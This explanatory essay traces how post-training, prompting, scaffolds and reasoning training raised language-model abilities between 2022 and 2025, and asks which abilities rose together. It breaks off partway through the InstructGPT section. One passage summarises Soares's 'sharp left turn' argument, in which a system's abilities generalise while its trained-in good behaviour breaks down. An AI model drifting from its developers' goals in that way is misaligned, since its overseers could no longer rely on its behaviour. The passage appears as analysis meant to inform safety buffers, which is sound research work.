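# Which abilities rose together in past jumps in language-model performance, from instruction tuning to reasoning models

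## What an elicitation jump is, and how to measure what moved

An elicitation jump is a large rise in a language model's measured performance that comes mainly from changes made after its main training run. Four stand out from 2022 to 2025: models that follow instructions, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, software that lets a model use tools, and models trained to reason at length before answering. Each time, people got much more out of a model without needing a much larger one. The main questions are which abilities rose together, which lagged behind, and how long a given group took to notice an ability after it became publicly available, a delay called the recognition lag.

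### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually follows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers call the amount of calculation "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model that has been pretrained but not trained further is called a base model.

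A base model continues text, which makes it awkward to use for tasks. Given a question, it may write the answer or more questions of the same kind, since web pages contain plenty of both. Early users therefore carefully worded the prompt, the text they gave the model to continue. A common technique was few-shot prompting, in which the prompt begins with a few solved examples and the model continues the pattern.

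Post-training is all training applied to a base model after pretraining. One form is instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers so that it does what users ask. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a maths problem or running tests on a piece of code. A reasoning model is trained, largely by RL, to write a long chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning, before its final answer.

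Some changes leave the model's numerical weights the same. For example, a user can ask for a chain of thought in the prompt, or a programmer can write a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools or memory, or calls it repeatedly in a loop. Both usually use extra compute at inference, when people run the finished model.

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, light training or added software.

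### The four episodes and what they cost

The training costs in the table come from three sources. The first is OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT. The second, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), works out costs from details in published papers. The third is an August 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

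| Episode | Dates | What changed | Extra training, as a share of pretraining compute | Extra compute at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | InstructGPT becomes the default in OpenAI's programming interface, January 2022; ChatGPT, November 2022 | Fine-tuning on human-written answers, then RLHF | Under 2% (OpenAI); about 0.31% (Davidson and colleagues) | None |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | Worked examples of reasoning in the prompt | None | Up to 10 times |
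| Early tool-using agents | WebGPT, December 2021; Toolformer, February 2023; AutoGPT, spring 2023 | Light training in the use of tools, or a scaffold that calls the model in a loop | About 0.01% for WebGPT's training on demonstrations, 0.1% for Toolformer, none for AutoGPT | From none (Toolformer) to about 80 times (LATS, an agent of late 2023 that searches over possible actions) |
| Reasoning models | o1-preview, September 2024; DeepSeek-R1, January 2025; o3, April 2025 | RL on long chains of thought | Most likely under 20% for OpenAI's early models (Epoch AI) | 10 to 20 times more output in one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

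These small shares are the main reason for calling the episodes elicitation. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3, its large model of 2020, on answers that hired labellers had written. It then trained a reward model on the labellers' rankings of competing outputs, and ran reinforcement learning against that reward model. OpenAI argued that this procedure could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. One way to think about the training, it suggested, was that it "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do but seldom did when prompted. In the announcement, OpenAI also acknowledged an alignment tax, a loss of performance on some tasks caused by training a model to behave as its users want.

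The numbers for reasoning models are less certain because OpenAI has not published how much compute o1's reasoning training used. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, worked from models with known details. DeepSeek-R1, whose scores were very close to o1's, used roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used under 1% and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning under 0.01%. These two are poor guides because they were first trained on chains of thought from other reasoning models, and the percentages leave out the compute used to train those models. OpenAI has also said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, almost certainly referring to reasoning training alone. If o3's reasoning training still used less than 20% of its pretraining compute, and o3 shares a base model with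 o1, then o1's reasoning training used less than 2%, about the same upper limit that OpenAI gave for InstructGPT.

By 2026, some post-training used a lot of compute. Post-training the coding model in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) used more compute than pretraining its base model. For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor put 85% of the compute into additional training on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Gains from training on this scale can't be classified as elicitation on the grounds that the training used little compute.

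### Small compute and new learning

Even when the share of training is tiny, the model may have learned something new, because a small amount of training can sometimes supply the one missing part of an ability.

Two papers provide decent evidence for elicitation. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining included only error-free maths solutions. Fine-tuning failed to teach it to correct errors unless it ran about as long as pretraining. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) reports transferring chain-of-thought ability from one model to a smaller base model by shifting the smaller model's internal activations. With no further training, the smaller model performed nearly as well as its post-trained version. The shift came from another model, so the base model had some outside help, but it is hard to see how one shift could carry a whole skill that the base model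 lacked.

A little algebra shows how light training can produce a big jump without teaching anything. Many forms of reinforcement learning reward good answers and penalise drift away from the base model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the best solution to that trade-off as

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Here p₀(y) is the chance that the base model gives answer y, q(y) is the chance after training, R(y) is the reward, and β sets how strongly training resists moving away from the base model. In an illustrative case, the base model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. The log-odds of a right answer start at about −6.9. The reward adds 1/0.1 = 10, which brings them to about 3.1, so the trained model answers correctly about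 96% of the time. On a benchmark this would look like a sudden new ability, although the base model could already give every one of those right answers.

By the same formula, an answer with zero probability stays at zero. In practice a language model gives almost every string of text some minute probability, so Li and Liu instead consider the set of behaviours a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts, which they call its accessible support. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and as creation of ability if it enlarges the set. Either can raise a score, and knowing whether the method was supervised or reinforcement learning isn't enough to tell which happened. Researchers often investigate this with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If the base model solves as many problems as the trained one when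 both get hundreds of tries, the training probably only made rare successes common.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found a case that is hard to explain as pure elicitation. Qu trained three small models on artificial tasks that chain simple operations together. Some versions could perform each operation but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that the reward could reinforce. After a modest amount of training on the combinations, reinforcement learning brought large gains. Whether the combinations were new abilities depends on what counts as an ability, since the models could already perform the parts but could not in practice complete the whole. Tasks this artificial can't show how often the same thing happens in commercial models, but they do show that a small amount of added training can determine whether reinforcement learning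 works. The term "elicitation jump" therefore refers to when a gain arrived, without implying that training created nothing new.

### Matched pairs

To find out what a change did, a researcher needs a matched pair, meaning two versions of one model that differ, as far as is known, only in that change. A joint rise is an improvement in several abilities across the same matched pair. Comparing last year's best model with this year's doesn't isolate the change, because the newer model usually also has more pretraining and newer data.

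Prompting gives the cleanest comparisons, because the same model answers with and without a chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, allows a nearly as clean comparison, since users can switch its extended thinking on and off. This isolates the effect of longer thinking but doesn't measure the effect of the training that made longer thinking useful. Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 share a pretrained model, and Composer 1.5 had twenty times as much reinforcement learning, according to Cursor, but its training also taught it to summarise its own work when it runs out of space in its context window.

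The pairs that matter most for the reasoning episode are much less reliable. Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, which it calls the likely predecessor, and treats o3 as another descendant of GPT-4o, though it concedes that o3 may well come from the later GPT-4.1. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that GPT-4o is the base of o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If it is right, these models form an unusually good series for studying post-training. DeepSeek published far more than OpenAI, but its pair is still hard to interpret because DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, was trained partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1.

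### Three ways to size a change

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. It is easy to read, but it treats every point as equal, which is a problem when scores are close to 100% on one test and around 50% on another.

Log-odds correct for some of this. If p is the share of right answers, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A rise from 50% to 75% takes that ratio from 1 to 3 and the log-odds from 0 to 1.1. A rise from 90% to 97% takes the ratio from 9 to about 32 and the log-odds from 2.2 to 3.5, a gain of 1.3. The second rise is larger in log-odds, even though it is 7 percentage points and the first is 25. It removes 70% of the errors, while the first removes half.

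Log-odds make gains in different abilities easier to compare. Suppose, as is standard in the theory of testing, that a model with skill s has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(s−d)) of correctly answering a question of difficulty d. The log-odds of a right answer then equal s − d, so if skill rises by 1, the log-odds rise by 1 on hard and easy questions alike, while the gain in points depends on where the model started. On a whole test with questions of mixed difficulty, this holds only roughly.

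Whether two abilities seem to have risen together can depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or log-odds. If a post-training change lifts a maths test from 50% to 75% and a knowledge test from 90% to 97%, maths gains 25 points and knowledge only 7, but in log-odds the two rise by similar amounts, knowledge slightly more.

The third measure asks what the same improvement would have cost by the old route of more pretraining. Davidson and colleagues call it the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

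1. Take a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement, and measure its performance p.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Often nobody has trained the larger model, so we can only find a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 without tools on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it could use a translation tool, so the gain there was about 1.

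Epoch AI uses a variant for reasoning models. It fits an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for one company's models, finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divides that by the compute of the non-reasoning partner. The estimates centre on about 10 and range from 1 to 100. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of compute, so that ln(p/(1−p)) = a + b ln C for score p and compute C, a change of Δ in log-odds equals a compute-equivalent gain of e^(Δ/b). For example, if tenfold compute adds 1.1 to the log-odds on some test, a rise from 50% to 75% is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10, and a rise from 90% to 97% is equivalent to multiplying it by about 15.

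The measure can mislead because the slope b differs from test to test. Where extra pretraining barely helps, b is small, so even a modest improvement becomes a very large factor. This is probably why the estimates for InstructGPT run from no gain on many language benchmarks to more than 3,900 on following instructions. A factor that large reflects how badly pretraining teaches models to follow instructions as much as it reflects the strength of the new method. The measure also doesn't work when the bare model can't do the task, as with many agent tasks, because then no amount of extra compute gives a sensible C′. And a gain of 5 on one benchmark is not equivalent to five times the compute overall, since pretraining tends to improve everything a little and most enhancements are narrower.

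Log-odds are the best default of the three scales for comparing abilities within one matched pair. A joint rise that appears on only one scale deserves suspicion.

### Measurement traps

Tests hide progress when scores are near the ceiling, so an ability that seems to lag may have improved more than its test could show. A model at 97% can gain 3 points at most, and if 3% of the answer key is wrong, 97% is the highest score that correct answers can earn. Converting scores to log-odds helps only partly, because it magnifies noise near the ceiling. On a test of 200 questions, one more right answer adds 0.02 to the log-odds of a model at 50% and 0.19 to those of a model at 97%, and at 100% the log-odds are infinite.

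A company that releases a reasoning model may also have updated the base model's pretraining data or its ordinary fine-tuning, and outsiders then credit the whole improvement to reasoning. This error is especially misleading when studying which abilities rose together, because better pretraining also raises many abilities at once.

Answer formats cause a different problem. Suppose a base model can answer 60% of the questions on a test, but the marking program can read only half of its replies. It scores 30%. If it is then trained to reply in the right format, it scores 60%, a rise of about 1.25 in log-odds with no new knowledge. Fixing the format raises scores on every test that uses it, so those scores rise together. To make the comparison fairer, evaluators can put solved examples in the older model's prompt or use a more lenient marking program. OpenAI did something similar when it gave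 GPT-3 a prefix that put it into an instruction-following mode, and the labellers still preferred InstructGPT.

A model's score depends on settings such as format, the number of attempts, the tools available and the amount of thinking allowed, and published papers often don't report them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models and found that only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Anyone who compiles a record of past jumps from such papers will sometimes mistake a difference in settings for a difference between models.

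Benchmarks are a biased sample of what people want from a model. Test-makers prefer questions with short answers that a program can check. Reasoning training relies on the same property, so, as Epoch AI points out, reasoning models do best at the kinds of tasks that fill the benchmarks. If scores on ten maths and coding tests rise together, they may all reflect a gain in one ability. Fewer tests cover writing, judgement and messy office work, so a lag there is easy to miss.

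### Why it matters whether abilities arrive together

Safety researchers care about joint rises because safeguards depend on warning time. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and chooses protections based on the results, but a cheap change made later can put those results out of date. If such changes improve one ability at a time, people can prepare for the next rise after seeing the first worrying score. But a model may become able to carry out a cyberattack when one change improves its code-writing, planning and persistence on long tasks together, even if none of the three would have allowed the attack alone, and there may be no intermediate model to learn from. The low cost adds to the risk because many people besides the original developer can try prompts, scaffolds and light fine-tuning on a model that is already in use. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer",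 in which protections start below the level of ability considered dangerous, to allow for enhancements that nobody has found yet. The buffer's width should depend on how much a single enhancement can improve a model and how many abilities it improves at once.

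## Three readings of the record

People who have looked at these four episodes disagree about how many abilities a single change can improve, and about whether it creates them or only brings them out. Three readings account for most of the disagreement, and some people hold more than one. On the joint-release reading, pretraining gives a model many abilities that users can't reach, and one change can bring out many of them at once. On the task-fit reading, each method improves the tasks that suit it, while the others lag. On the access reading, much of each jump came from making existing abilities easier to use or more reliable.

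### Joint release

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a well-known account of joint release in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that models have excellent raw abilities but start out "hobbled". Language models, he says, once did maths roughly as a person would who had to answer a hard problem with the first thing that came to mind, until chain-of-thought prompting let them work through the steps. He calls such changes "unhobbling" and also lists RLHF, scaffolds, tools and longer context windows. He thinks the abilities are already there because a model must build rich internal representations to predict internet text well, though by default it uses them only to guess the next word.

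Aschenbrenner's best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR (2024) ran agents on the raw pretrained GPT-4, the version OpenAI first released and the June 2023 update. Comparisons like this come close to matched pairs. Aschenbrenner quotes METR results in which the base model completed 5% of a set of agent tasks and GPT-4 as first released completed 20%. Later post-training, tools and scaffolds together raised the figure to nearly 40%. In log-odds, the first gain is about 1.6 and the second about 1.0. These are large rises, but a single total can't show whether planning, coding and persistence all improved or whether one of them had been limiting the others.

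Between its release and mid-2024, GPT-4 went from about 50% to 72% on MATH, which consists of competition problems, and from about 40% to 50% on GPQA, which consists of very hard science questions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, attributed the improvement to post-training. GPT-4 also gained nearly 100 points on a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. On that scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. Maths, science and general usefulness all rose, but maths rose more than science, with a log-odds gain of 0.94 compared with 0.41.

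Other items on Aschenbrenner's list fit the task-fit reading just as well. He estimates that chain of thought is worth a more than tenfold increase in compute, but only on maths and reasoning problems. His figures for scaffolds come from coding. GPT-4 solved about 2% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench benchmark on its own, and 14% to 23% inside Devin, a coding agent. He also makes an exception for long projects, because hardly anything on the internet records a person's complete reasoning over a month of work. He sees no reason why base models would have learned to reason for that long, and he expects developers to need a new kind of training to teach it.

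Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, gave a theoretical reason to expect abilities to arrive together. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that some team will eventually build an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. Humans reached the Moon in a similar way, since natural selection never bred them for rocket engineering. He calls this point the "sharp left turn". His argument runs roughly as follows:

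1. Many different kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
2. A simple logical structure lies behind those lessons, much as arithmetic lies behind countless facts about adding and dividing bags of apples.
3. Training therefore tends to pull a system towards the general lessons, like a ball rolling into a well, and a system that has learned them becomes better at everything that depends on them.
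4. No similar pull exists towards the goals its developers want, so the good behaviour they trained in earlier breaks down as the abilities spread.

The main real-world support for Soares's forecast of a sharp left turn is one case, human evolution. He reports several replies to this argument, including that humans outdid other animals because they invented culture, and that an AI built inside an existing culture would get no such advantage. He chose not to argue further in that essay. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he didn't say which levels. His forecast is also about a more capable system than any in the four episodes, so their record can't refute it. The episodes can show whether abilities that look unrelated share enough underlying skill to improve together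 in the models of 2022 to 2025.

### What the benchmark correlations show

The broadest data in favour of joint release come from Epoch AI, which studied 15 benchmarks chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other, then calculated a rank correlation for each pair, which measures how similar the models' rankings are on the two benchmarks. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. If developers had to improve maths and coding separately, one might expect a much bigger gap.

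But a high correlation is compatible with a jump in only one ability. Suppose that five successive models get these scores:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Writing | 12 | 22 | 32 | 42 | 42 |

Each of the first three steps adds 10 points to both subjects. The last adds 30 to mathematics and nothing to writing. The models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in mathematics and 1, 2, 3, 4.5 and 4.5 in writing, where the last two tie. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.97. The ordinary correlation, which accounts for the size of the gaps between scores, is still 0.87. The last step raised only mathematics, but anyone who saw only these correlations would conclude that the two abilities move together. The correlations are high because they compare the models' levels, and most of the variation in levels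 comes from the steady progress before the jump.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the range of release dates affects its results, warning in its shorter newsletter write-up that models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and practically any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests comprehension of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

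Comparing only models from the same period reduces this problem. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this with two maths tests, a coding test and a test of general knowledge. Among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation between tests was 0.90, and a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived, the average correlation was 0.43 and the factor accounted for 64%. We would expect this drop if task fit mattered, since Krakauer's second factor seems to separate long searches for an answer from broad recall. But four models are far too few to settle the question, and correlations also fall when scores approach the maximum.

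Studies with more models still tend to find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation, though it interpreted this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies. One found that a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. The other found separate abilities for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, with comprehension correlating only moderately with the other two (0.43 and 0.51). Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so some of the apparent shared ability may just be an effect of size.

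Even a perfect general factor wouldn't show why scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each of them because customers want models that are good at many things. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. When Epoch AI removed the general factor from its data, the next pattern it found was a tendency, strongest in Anthropic's Claude models, to be good at agent tasks and bad at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, and the skill apparently didn't carry over to advanced maths, which is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Epoch AI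 doesn't put much weight on this because the pattern was barely distinguishable from noise.

The correlation argument therefore supports joint release less strongly than the two medians suggest. It shows that better models tend to be better at most things, which is consistent with all three readings. Matched pairs are better evidence of what a single post-training change did.

### Task fit

Epoch AI's essay on the promise of reasoning models, from early 2025, makes the clearest case for task fit. It predicts that reasoning models will become "narrowly superhuman" at what it calls pure reasoning tasks. These are tasks for which the pretraining data contains a lot of relevant information and a program can check solutions with little compute. Checking matters because reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. A proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof,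 can score attempts automatically and in parallel. A robot arm learning to load a dishwasher may need several minutes for one attempt, so its training gets far fewer scores.

The essay put the chance at about 3 in 5 that by the end of 2027 an AI would be better than top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems. To count, the AI would have to correctly prove or disprove arbitrary mathematical statements within 30 days more often than any individual mathematician could. The essay predicted that agents that reliably operate a computer would arrive much later. Most paid work might lag too, as video editing illustrates. Instructions for editing software are easy to find online, but the expertise needed to make each moment of a video look right isn't written down in any usable form, and judging a particular cut takes a person's time.

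On this account, how easily work can be checked matters more than whether it belongs to science or the arts. The essay suggested that reasoning models might also greatly improve legal writing and financial modelling, because another language model may be able to recognise good work reliably. If so, an ability that lagged in one jump may rise in the next as automatic judges improve.

A 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner in Lawfare, an online law and national security publication, made a related objection to comparing models with schoolchildren. A typical high-school student can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief, while models often could write the list but couldn't be trusted with the brief. Putting human and model intelligence on one axis hides this unevenness. However, the objection is about how good models were at different tasks,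 not how much they improved, and a model with uneven abilities could still improve evenly.

Small training experiments provide more direct evidence. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) started from one base model and trained it with verifiable rewards. Training on CountDown, a number puzzle that the study classes as maths, raised the average score on other puzzles from 9.07% to 21.13% (a log-odds gain of 1.0) but cut the coding score from 67.46% to 29.59% (a loss of 1.6). *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model. Training on any one of four subjects raised its score on a maths test by about 20 points. Science improved somewhat after training on other subjects, while logic and puzzles responded mainly to training on their own kind of problem. Commercial developers train on many subjects at once, which probably prevents the worst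 losses, so these results are better evidence of how far the effects of a single kind of training spread than of how a finished product will perform.

It is harder to say whether creative writing is one of the abilities that lag. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation. The factor remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Creativity and reasoning are therefore at least partly separate across models, so one could rise without the other, but the study doesn't show whether this happened in any of the four episodes.

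### Access and reliability

The access reading covers two kinds of improvement. In the first, a model has an ability that users struggle to reach, perhaps because it doesn't treat the prompt as a request. In the second, the model succeeds only occasionally, and training makes it succeed most of the time. OpenAI took this view of InstructGPT, and Schulman and his colleague Jan Leike later described ChatGPT in similar terms. Aschenbrenner holds it too, since he thinks unhobbling releases abilities, which must therefore already be in the base model.

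The CountDown experiment shows how much of a jump can come from better access to skills a model already has. The base model scored 1.05% on CountDown and the trained model 76.6%. Some of that gain probably came from following the rules better, not from new mathematical skill, because the researchers found that the base model struggled to use every number exactly once, as the game requires. The maths result in *When Domains Interact* is open to a similar interpretation. If training on logic or science raises maths scores about as much as training on maths does, the maths skill was probably there beforehand.

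Reliability is easier to test, using pass@k. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), one training method substantially raised single-attempt scores on a broad knowledge test but left pass@4 at 73.9%, slightly below the base model's 74.5%. A second method raised both scores.

The case for access is weakest where the base model almost never succeeds, however many attempts it gets. An ability described as "already there" could have been of little use to anyone in that case. Reliability also matters in practice, even if no individual answer is new. A programmer can hand over work to a model that succeeds 95% of the time that they couldn't hand over to one that succeeds 20% of the time. For people worried about misuse, a rise in reliability may matter as much as a new ability.

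### Where the readings part

Joint release and task fit are rival answers to the question of how widely gains spread. Access is mainly an answer to a separate question, whether the ability existed before the change. A jump can therefore release old abilities across the board or release them in only one subject, and evidence for access doesn't by itself count against either of the other two readings. For a matched pair, the readings lead to different expectations on four points:

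| Disputed point | Joint release | Task fit | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of gains | Similar log-odds gains in many abilities, including some that the change didn't target | Large gains where the method suits the task, with little change or losses elsewhere | Gains wherever the older version misread requests, broke rules or was inconsistent |
| Added or released ability | Mostly released, perhaps by one missing skill | Training may add ability on the tasks it rewards | Released: the older version does nearly as well with careful prompting or many attempts |
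| Safety-relevant abilities | They rise along with everything else | They rise first where success is cheap to check | The older version already had them, though weak tests may have missed them |
| Speed of notice | Many groups notice at about the same time | Specialists in the improved tasks notice first | People notice when the ability becomes easy to use, possibly long after it first existed |

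The most useful tests of breadth would cover abilities that the training didn't reward. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a commercial model saw in training, so they can't tell which tests are unusual for it. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which could make abilities look more separate than they are.

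The dispute about added ability depends partly on the idea of a missing skill. If a model can already write code, make plans and recall facts but can't correct its own mistakes, then teaching it to do so could improve its performance on all long tasks at once. Aschenbrenner expected something like this when he suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to check their work, make plans and search for solutions. In such a case, adding one narrow skill would release many existing abilities together, so evidence that training added something doesn't by itself rule out joint release.

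The readings imply different patterns for developers to watch for in safety-relevant abilities. If Soares is right, dangerous abilities rise together while good behaviour fails to keep up. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. Under task fit, developers should expect hacking to improve early, since a program can check whether an attack on a test system worked, and biological work that needs a laboratory to improve later. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, observes that cyber threats have materialised faster than threats in other domains. It attributes this partly to the skills that AI development rewards and partly to the environment being entirely digital. That order is some support for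 task fit, but hacking could also have come first because an attacker needs no physical equipment.

Analysts who follow benchmarks might notice a jump in performance quickly. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months using its Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. A jump confined to one subject would move such an index less than a broad one and be easier to miss. Businesses may take much longer to notice. Aschenbrenner predicted a "sonic boom", in which companies are still rebuilding their workflows around one generation of models when a far more capable one arrives that they can simply put to work. The economic effects would then appear suddenly, even if the underlying abilities had improved step by step.

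## Instruction tuning: new ability or easier access?

InstructGPT is a good first test of the three readings because OpenAI ran GPT-3 and its tuned versions on the same prompts and benchmarks. The models share an architecture and a base, so they are nearly matched pairs. Most of the results favour the access reading. The largest gains were in doing what the user had asked, and a well-written prompt gave GPT-3 about half of that improvement without tuning. Scores on several ordinary language tests fell after tuning. The later GPT-3.5 models are harder to interpret because OpenAI changed the base model as well as the tuning.

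### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three training steps:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This training set had about 13,000 prompts.
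2. Labellers ranked between four and nine competing outputs for each prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained the reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, on these rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, training fits those numbers to the formula

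P(labeller prefers A) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that a labeller will prefer one answer to the other. Ranking is an efficient way to collect this data, since a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 separate comparisons.

In the third step, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π₁(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π₁ is the fine-tuned model from the first step. The second term penalises drift, as in Li and Liu's formula, but measures it from the fine-tuned model and not the raw base. OpenAI also trained a version with an extra term, which rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text while it learns from the reward model. The name InstructGPT usually means this version.

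### What improved

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. Labellers even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

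The preference rate fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix that put it into an instruction-following mode. To find the prefix, two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3, and they chose the prefix that scored highest on the reward model. In log-odds, the drop is from 1.73 to 0.90. If preferences follow the reward model's formula, log-odds can be subtracted, so the prefix alone accounted for 0.84 of the 1.73, and a couple of hours of skilled prompt-writing recovered about half of the gain. That half is hard to describe as new ability, and the rest may have needed training or only a better prompt.

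InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The gain depended heavily on the prompt. By the automatic scores in the paper's appendix, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 25% to 69% with a plain question-and-answer prompt, but only from 24% to 32% with added instructions to research each answer carefully and say "I have no comment" when unsure. The second gain was smaller partly because InstructGPT became more willing to decline.

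On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the share of outputs with invented content fell from 41% to 21%. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often, such as a limit of two paragraphs. But it still made odd mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that there were many theories instead of rejecting the premise.

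The best evidence that instruction tuning released existing abilities together comes from tasks that the training barely covered. More than 96% of the training data was in English, and very little involved code. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, InstructGPT gave an explanation that wasn't quite correct, while GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations and didn't measure the behaviour across a larger set. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

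GPT-3 could already do this kind of work with more careful prompting, and it answered the question about the code about half the time. The habit of treating text as a request was what spread from English to French and code. This fits both the access reading and a version of joint release in which one missing skill had held back many others.

### What stayed flat and what fell

InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Both use pairs of sentences that can reveal a stereotype and measure how evenly a model divides its probability between them, with a higher score for a more even split. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored 0.735 on Winogender and InstructGPT scored 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, they scored 0.410 and 0.413. When the prompt asked for respectful behaviour, InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on both tests.

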